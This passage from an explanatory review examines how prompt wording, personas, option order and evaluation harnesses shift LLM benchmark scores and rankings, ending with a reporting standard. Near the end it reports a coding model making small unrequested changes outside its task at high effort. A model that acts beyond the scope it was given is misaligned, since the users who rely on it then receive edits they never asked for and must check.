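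| Paired questions whose answer changes with the place | The answer changes correctly | The model gives the same default answer everywhere |

No single control is enough to tell where a gain came from. For example, an expert role could produce higher scores than an irrelevant one because it better indicates what a good answer looks like, without helping the model recall anything.

The names and favourite colours that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested are irrelevant roles of roughly this kind, and they often changed accuracy. Two studies of behaviour used more closely matched controls. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an investor persona and repeated it at every step of a simulation. The control repeated regulatory text of the same length in the same position. The persona changed behaviour about ten times as much as the regulatory text, which had almost no effect. *When Role-playing,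 Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) replaced facts about a historical figure with neutral facts of equal length. In Qwen3-8B, only facts about that figure had the expected effect on the model's internal activations. Neither study measured benchmark accuracy, but the same design would work for it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a format instruction by varying it separately from the role. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives five models 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency. This design can estimate what a persona adds when the format stays the same, and whether the two interfere. In the closest test to using demonstrations from another field, Min and colleagues used unrelated sentences as the demonstration inputs, which lowered most models' scores.

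Many model answers change when the options are reordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* asked 1,140 MMLU questions with the options in every rotated order. Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice at least once on 54.7% of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B on 31.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5% and GPT-4.1 mini on 20.3%. If a role description seems to correct the answers to some of these questions, its effect may be no greater than that of reordering the options.

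When the researchers asked Llama to reason first, its accuracy depended much less on the position of the right answer, but the model still changed its choice on 53.3% of the questions. So removing a preference for certain letters doesn't make the answers stable. Uzor and colleagues used one shuffled order, which significantly lowered accuracy in four of their eight models.

### Measuring what the model has stored

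Controls for format can show that a gain isn't superficial, but they don't separate $K$ from $r$. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, with two phrasings in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might ask where a band played its first concert, and a question in the other might ask which band played its first concert there.

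The researchers sampled eight responses to each question. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either of the two tests that included the passage. It counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. In the formula's terms, $K$ was above 0.95 and $r$ was somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. For a single question, $r$ is probably higher, since the test required success on all four questions. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

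This makes it plausible that a prompt could raise a strong model's score just by improving recall, although Calderon and colleagues didn't test roles. Their result may not apply to local knowledge, because Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, while many local customs and expressions are poorly documented anywhere.

Repeated sampling can also underestimate what a model knows, because a model may have stored an answer that it never gives. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though its internal state ranked that answer above every wrong one.

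A prompt can improve recall without providing any facts. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. On questions that people had typed into Google, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM 62B and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

Part of that gain came from voting, because the researchers compared the most common answer from 20 recitations with a single direct answer. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, they also took a vote over 20 chain-of-thought answers. PaLM scored 20.5% with direct answers, 23.7% with chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation, so recitation scored almost 3 points higher than chain of thought with the same number of votes.

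The opposite approach is to supply the fact, which removes the need for recall. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of facts, gave models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Every model improved greatly, and Gemma 4 31B moved from below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to above both. Smaller models still made many mistakes with the page, so they also had trouble selecting and combining the facts.

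*ListQA* attributes most of the original errors to missing knowledge, but the page would also help if a model had stored the facts and couldn't recall them. Reasoning helped far less than the page did on this benchmark, which suggests that some facts were missing, or at least hard to recall.

### The same question in two places

A model that gives the American answer to every question can score well on American questions while ignoring the place. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built LocalNewsQA from English-language news to test whether the answer changes when the place does. A question such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" has a different answer in each country.

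The benchmark has 18,700 questions from 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the place, and the other 1,700 need the prompt to supply it. Each of the 1,700 is paired with a second place where the right answer is different. Three people checked a sample of 100 questions and accepted all 50 that named the place and 46 of the 50 that didn't, so a small share of the paired questions are probably faulty.

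The strictest measure counts a pair only if the model answers correctly for both places. A less strict measure compares the model's scores for the two competing answers, and counts a switch if the scores move towards the right answer for each place. Neither better formatting nor a fixed preference for one answer can produce a switch.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the benchmark to test a change in pretraining. They trained small models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the top of each article, then named the place in the test prompt for both versions. With 1 billion weights, the model trained without these labels switched answers on 6.0% of the pairs, and the one trained with them on 7.8%. With 3 billion weights, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. When the prompts for both places were identical, the rate was necessarily zero. The researchers trained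 each version only once, so the small advantage from the labels could partly reflect differences between training runs.

The same pairs would make a good test of regional roles. In the CAB-Igbo experiment, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between personas from the Nigerian states of Imo and Ebonyi. But the right option was the same for both states, so even a model with full knowledge of their differences could have scored the same under both personas. With LocalNewsQA, researchers could ask one question with "You are an expert in Japan" and again with "You are an expert in Australia", and check whether the answer changed to the correct one for each country. A baseline that also names the country would isolate the effect of the word "expert".

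## Should models be compared on one shared prompt or on the best prompt for each?

A role description or a set of examples that raises one model's score can lower another's, so the choice of prompt can decide which model scores higher. Evaluators can give every model the same prompt, search for a good prompt for each model, or run several prompts on every model and report the average and spread of the scores.

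### Three protocols

Write $S_M(p)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ with prompt $p$. A benchmark with one fixed prompt $p_0$ reports $S_M(p_0)$. Prompt optimization looks for the prompt with the highest score, so it tries to approach $\max_p S_M(p)$. A benchmark with $k$ prompts reports the average,

$$\bar S_M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_M(p_i),$$

along with some measure of spread, such as the range. Here are invented scores for two models:

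| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 82% |
| 2 | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 79% | 74% |
| Average | 79% | 78% |
| Range | 2 points | 16 points |

If the benchmark uses only prompt 1, model Y leads by 4 points. If it uses only prompt 2, model X leads by 9. With the best prompt for each model, Y leads by 6. When scores are averaged across prompts, X leads by 1.

Testing every model on the same prompt measures default behaviour, which matters to people who will use a model without adjusting the prompt. Optimizing the prompt for each model measures the best performance it can reach, which is useful to safety testers and to companies that will tune the prompts in their products. The average and range of scores across prompts measure typical performance and sensitivity to wording, which is useful to people who write their own prompts and can't test each one.

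### Rankings before and after optimization

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested how much a ranking changes when each model gets its own prompt. They compared five models from 2024 on three public datasets and five datasets from the software company SAP. Their optimization program used GPT-4o to criticize each model's instructions and suggest changes, and kept a new version only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions.

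They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's $\tau$, the rank correlation that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used for personas. Five models make ten pairs, so if seven keep their order and three reverse it, $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Tied scores require a small correction, so some of these values aren't multiples of 0.2:

| Dataset | Test items | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 0.11 |
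| OpenBookQA (science and common sense) | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Product advice in the role of a consultant | 74 | −0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The mean is 0.23, so about six in ten pairs kept their order. In the consultant task, the model that ranked first with the original prompt ranked last after optimization.

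Some of the largest gains came from changing the format of the answers. On GSM8K, the scoring code took the last number in a response as the answer. Model D correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees left, but its last sentence ended "after 10 years", so the code recorded 10. The optimized prompt told the model to highlight the final answer at the end, and Model D's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. The optimized prompt also dropped the original's instruction to act "as an expert problem solver".

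Model A's result on OpenBookQA probably has a similar cause. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 96.8% with optimized instructions, but it reached 97.4% with the original instructions and some randomly chosen examples. The model could evidently answer almost all the questions as long as the prompt showed how to give the answers.

The study is weaker evidence about how much rankings change in general. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. They used one method to optimize instructions and one model as the critic. They also ran each optimization only once, so there is no way to tell how much the rankings would have changed if they had tested the same prompts again. The original GSM8K scores all lay within 4.4 points of each other on 300 questions, so chance could easily have changed their order. The database task also reused test items for training,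 although leaving that task out raises the mean $\tau$ only to 0.27.

An optimized prompt isn't necessarily the best one. In a separate test, the researchers optimized the instructions and examples together. Model C scored 82.3% on GSM8K with the optimized combination and 92.7% with the original instructions and random examples.

### How much did a better shared prompt achieve?

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) framework to test six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine. They compared HELM's usual prompt, which has no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning, with four alternatives. One restated HELM's instruction in a standard layout, one added a request for step-by-step reasoning, and two used automatic searches for good examples or instructions.

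Using the best of the five prompts for each model raised accuracy by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. But Aali and colleagues picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions, which favours the tuned results. Most of the gain also came from asking every model for reasoning, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The new layout had raised it from 60.5% to 61.4%, and the two automatic searches averaged only 66.3%.

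These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Shared step-by-step prompt | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The six models rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 23.1 points with HELM's prompt to 13.7 with the shared step-by-step prompt. Tuning the prompt for each model narrows the gap only slightly further, to 12.8.

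HELM's original prompt put some models at a disadvantage. o3 Mini, a reasoning model, worked through the problems whether or not the prompt asked it to, but the other models mostly did so only when asked. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude scored 35.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The models shared the same prompt in each comparison, but they all reasoned before answering only when given the step-by-step prompt.

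These results support using a better shared prompt more strongly than using a separate prompt for each model. They may understate how much tuning the prompt can help, because the researchers tried only a few methods and ran each search once. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, tuning raised Qwen3 4B's score to 78.8%, compared with 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning.

### Choosing prompts to climb a leaderboard

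If developers can choose their own prompts, they can improve a model's rank without improving the model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so software can search, group and compare them. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. The researchers had three language models write instructions, checked them by hand, and tested about 40 per task on six embedding models and 11 datasets.

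When bge-large used its best instruction for each task and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. A developer could produce that rise just by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, even bge-small, which normally came last. That would require one party to control every model's prompts, as someone publishing a biased comparison might.

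For most models, the published score was above the median score that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen obtained with their own instructions. The developers may have picked favourable prompts, but they may also have trained the models on those prompts. All six models had at most 0.6 billion weights, and larger models may be less sensitive to the prompt.

Prompt choice affects rankings most among models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with a generic, a standard and a more specific version of each prompt. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models moved by as many as seven places, mainly in the middle of the ranking, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed the same. A reader can therefore trust a large gap on a one-prompt leaderboard more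 than the exact order of models in the middle.

### Do good prompts transfer between models?

Early evidence suggested that a good prompt for one model may not be good for another, which would prevent evaluators from optimizing one prompt and sharing it. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, the 2021 study of example order, reported a correlation of only 0.05 between the rankings of different orders for a model with 2.7 billion weights and one with 175 billion. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, summarizes this and several later studies with similar results, including one in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even within a model family.

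Newer results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized system prompts for a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, then gave each prompt to other models. Their accuracy fell an average of 1.4 points below their own baselines. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model raised another's average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

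Examples can also transfer between models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts as far as possible for one model and then ran them on others. Most of the short prompts still preserved the effect of the full ones, but one shortened for a Qwen2.5 model failed on all five of the other models. The experiment did not measure whether the prompts raised accuracy.

The chess prompts may have transferred better because they contained advice about the puzzles that any model could use, whereas a prompt that corrects one model's habits does little to help a model that doesn't have them. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model is neutral. If developers refined a benchmark's prompt while testing a particular model, they may have unintentionally given that model a small advantage.

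### The case for a fixed prompt

A fixed prompt takes little effort to use, and anyone can rerun the test with it. It also prevents developers from putting more work into prompts for their own model than for a rival's. HELM's creators, quoted by Aali and colleagues, also wanted to encourage models that work with ordinary requests and don't need "model-specific incantations". A model that needs a carefully tuned prompt is less convenient to use, and a benchmark that tunes the prompt for each model hides this weakness.

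Cost is a weak objection to tuning a prompt for each model when the questions are short. The most expensive search in the HELM experiment cost less than $10, so tuning a prompt for all 42 combinations of model and benchmark would cost under $420. The examples the search found also added roughly 1,800 tokens to every question, which raises the cost of each run. The objection is much stronger for long tasks. One run of a current model on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 can cost about $19,000, so trying 16 prompts on the full set would cost around $300,000.

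Evaluators can address the worry about unequal tuning by giving every model the same search method, number of trials and training questions. Some models may still benefit more than others. For example, an optimizer that relies on GPT-4o's suggestions may write prompts that suit some models better. If evaluators publish the final prompts, others can reproduce the results without repeating the search, which might find different prompts.

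Choosing prompts on held-out questions keeps the search from overfitting to the test questions, but a reliable choice requires enough held-out questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Aali and colleagues had only 35 questions for building prompts and 35 for choosing between them. One optimizer's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B then scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's original prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing prompts on random samples of 50 GSM8K questions. The prompt that ranked first most often did so in only about 40% of the samples. Rankings were more stable with 200 questions but still far from perfectly consistent.

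For a public leaderboard, the best compromise is probably to test every model on a small set of shared prompts that allow reasoning, and report each model's average score and range. Developers could add a tuned score in a separate column. A company choosing a model for one task has more reason to tune the prompt for each candidate, since it will use the tuned prompt afterwards.

### From Gemini and GPT-4 to current practice

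The best-known dispute over mismatched prompts dates from December 2023, when Google introduced Gemini Ultra and reported an MMLU score of 90.0% for it and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score came from a five-shot prompt. For Gemini, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed, or a single direct answer if they didn't.

Google's technical report included the matching figures:

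| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points when both models used the simpler method, and Gemini led by 2.7 when both used the more elaborate one. Both comparisons are fair. The announcement's comparison was unfair because it set Gemini's score with its best method against GPT-4's score with its weaker one.

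In September 2026, a larger mismatch arose over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The tests used different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carried over only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and summarizing long sessions.

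OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote explaining that Astra used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, and that many news reports, including its own, repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize now plans to publish and label both kinds of result, so that readers can compare models under the same conditions and also see what each can do with its developer's features.

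Even one paragraph of instructions can make a close result hard to interpret. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks that penalizes changes outside the task, OpenAI ran Astra with an extra message that included "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity." OpenAI published the full message and said that it resembled one in its coding product and "was not optimized for the eval". On the extended version of the benchmark, Astra scored 64.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%.

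Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort for making small, unrequested changes, and that it made fewer of them when told to be brief. Anthropic published the score it got without that instruction, to keep to the official test. Both companies were open about what they did, but a lead of 0.9 points doesn't show which model would be ahead if both had received such advice, or if neither had.

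These documents give more detail about reasoning effort, tools and harnesses than about in-context examples, whose number older reports usually stated. Anthropic's standard configuration uses maximum effort and default sampling settings, with scores averaged over five trials, and Anthropic notes departures from it. OpenAI reports a model's highest score at any effort level, so a model with several levels has more chances to score well. Both companies take some rivals' scores from other organizations' reports, so one row of a table can mix results from several set-ups.

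The effect of the set-up varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8% with the same harness. On a hard set of questions about US Treasury documents, Anthropic measured 67.1% for Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, with the documents supplied as extracted text. Databricks, which created the benchmark, measured 57.9% for Fable 5 when the model read the documents as images.

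Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. When Fable 5's safety filters flagged a prompt, Anthropic's apps passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators either let the older model answer or counted the refusal as a failure. Two groups could therefore publish different scores for Fable 5 from identical prompts.

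### A weak prompt gives only a lower bound

If a model scores 40% with one prompt, some other prompt might bring out more, but the first result already shows that it can reach about 40%. In the notation above,

$$S_M(p_0) \le \max_p S_M(p).$$

The score is a lower bound on what the model can achieve, unless chance or flaws in the test inflate it. If the model had seen the answers in training, for example, its score would be too high for its skill.

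OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how far below its best a model can score. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the same model weights. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger difference between the two kinds of harness.

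The choice of prompt matters when developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. One success can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that fails under the test's conditions may still succeed if someone misusing it finds a better prompt, adds tools or tries again. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

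Developers base some safety decisions on judgements of what a model can't do. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The reliability of the second conclusion depends on how well the testers brought out the model's best performance. Both companies also run some of their tests without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, since a refusal could hide what the model can do.

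A default prompt is still useful in safety testing because it can show how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, which a search for the most capable behaviour doesn't measure.

### A short reporting standard

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by following seven rules:

1. Publish every prompt in full, including the system message, any role description, the demonstrations and the instructions to a model that grades the answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the grader's prompt changed the ranking of four models so much on one task that the average $\tau$ was only 0.18.
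2. Include a shared prompt that lets every model reason before answering. In the HELM experiment, this brought most of the gain that tuning for each model achieved.
3. Run several wordings and give the average and range, especially when models have similar scores. Some models in *MÖVE* moved seven places between prompts.
4. Compare tuned scores only with tuned scores, and state the search method and number of trials for each model. Gemini's lead over GPT-4 depended on which method Google used for both.
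5. Choose prompts on questions outside the test set, and use enough of them. With 35 questions, an optimizer chose a prompt for Llama that did worse than the one it replaced.
6. Report how many responses the scoring code couldn't read, and check a sample of those marked wrong. Sadjoli and colleagues found a correct answer of 91 that the code had recorded as 10.
7. When claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, list the prompts, tools, settings and numbers of attempts that the testers tried. Two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.
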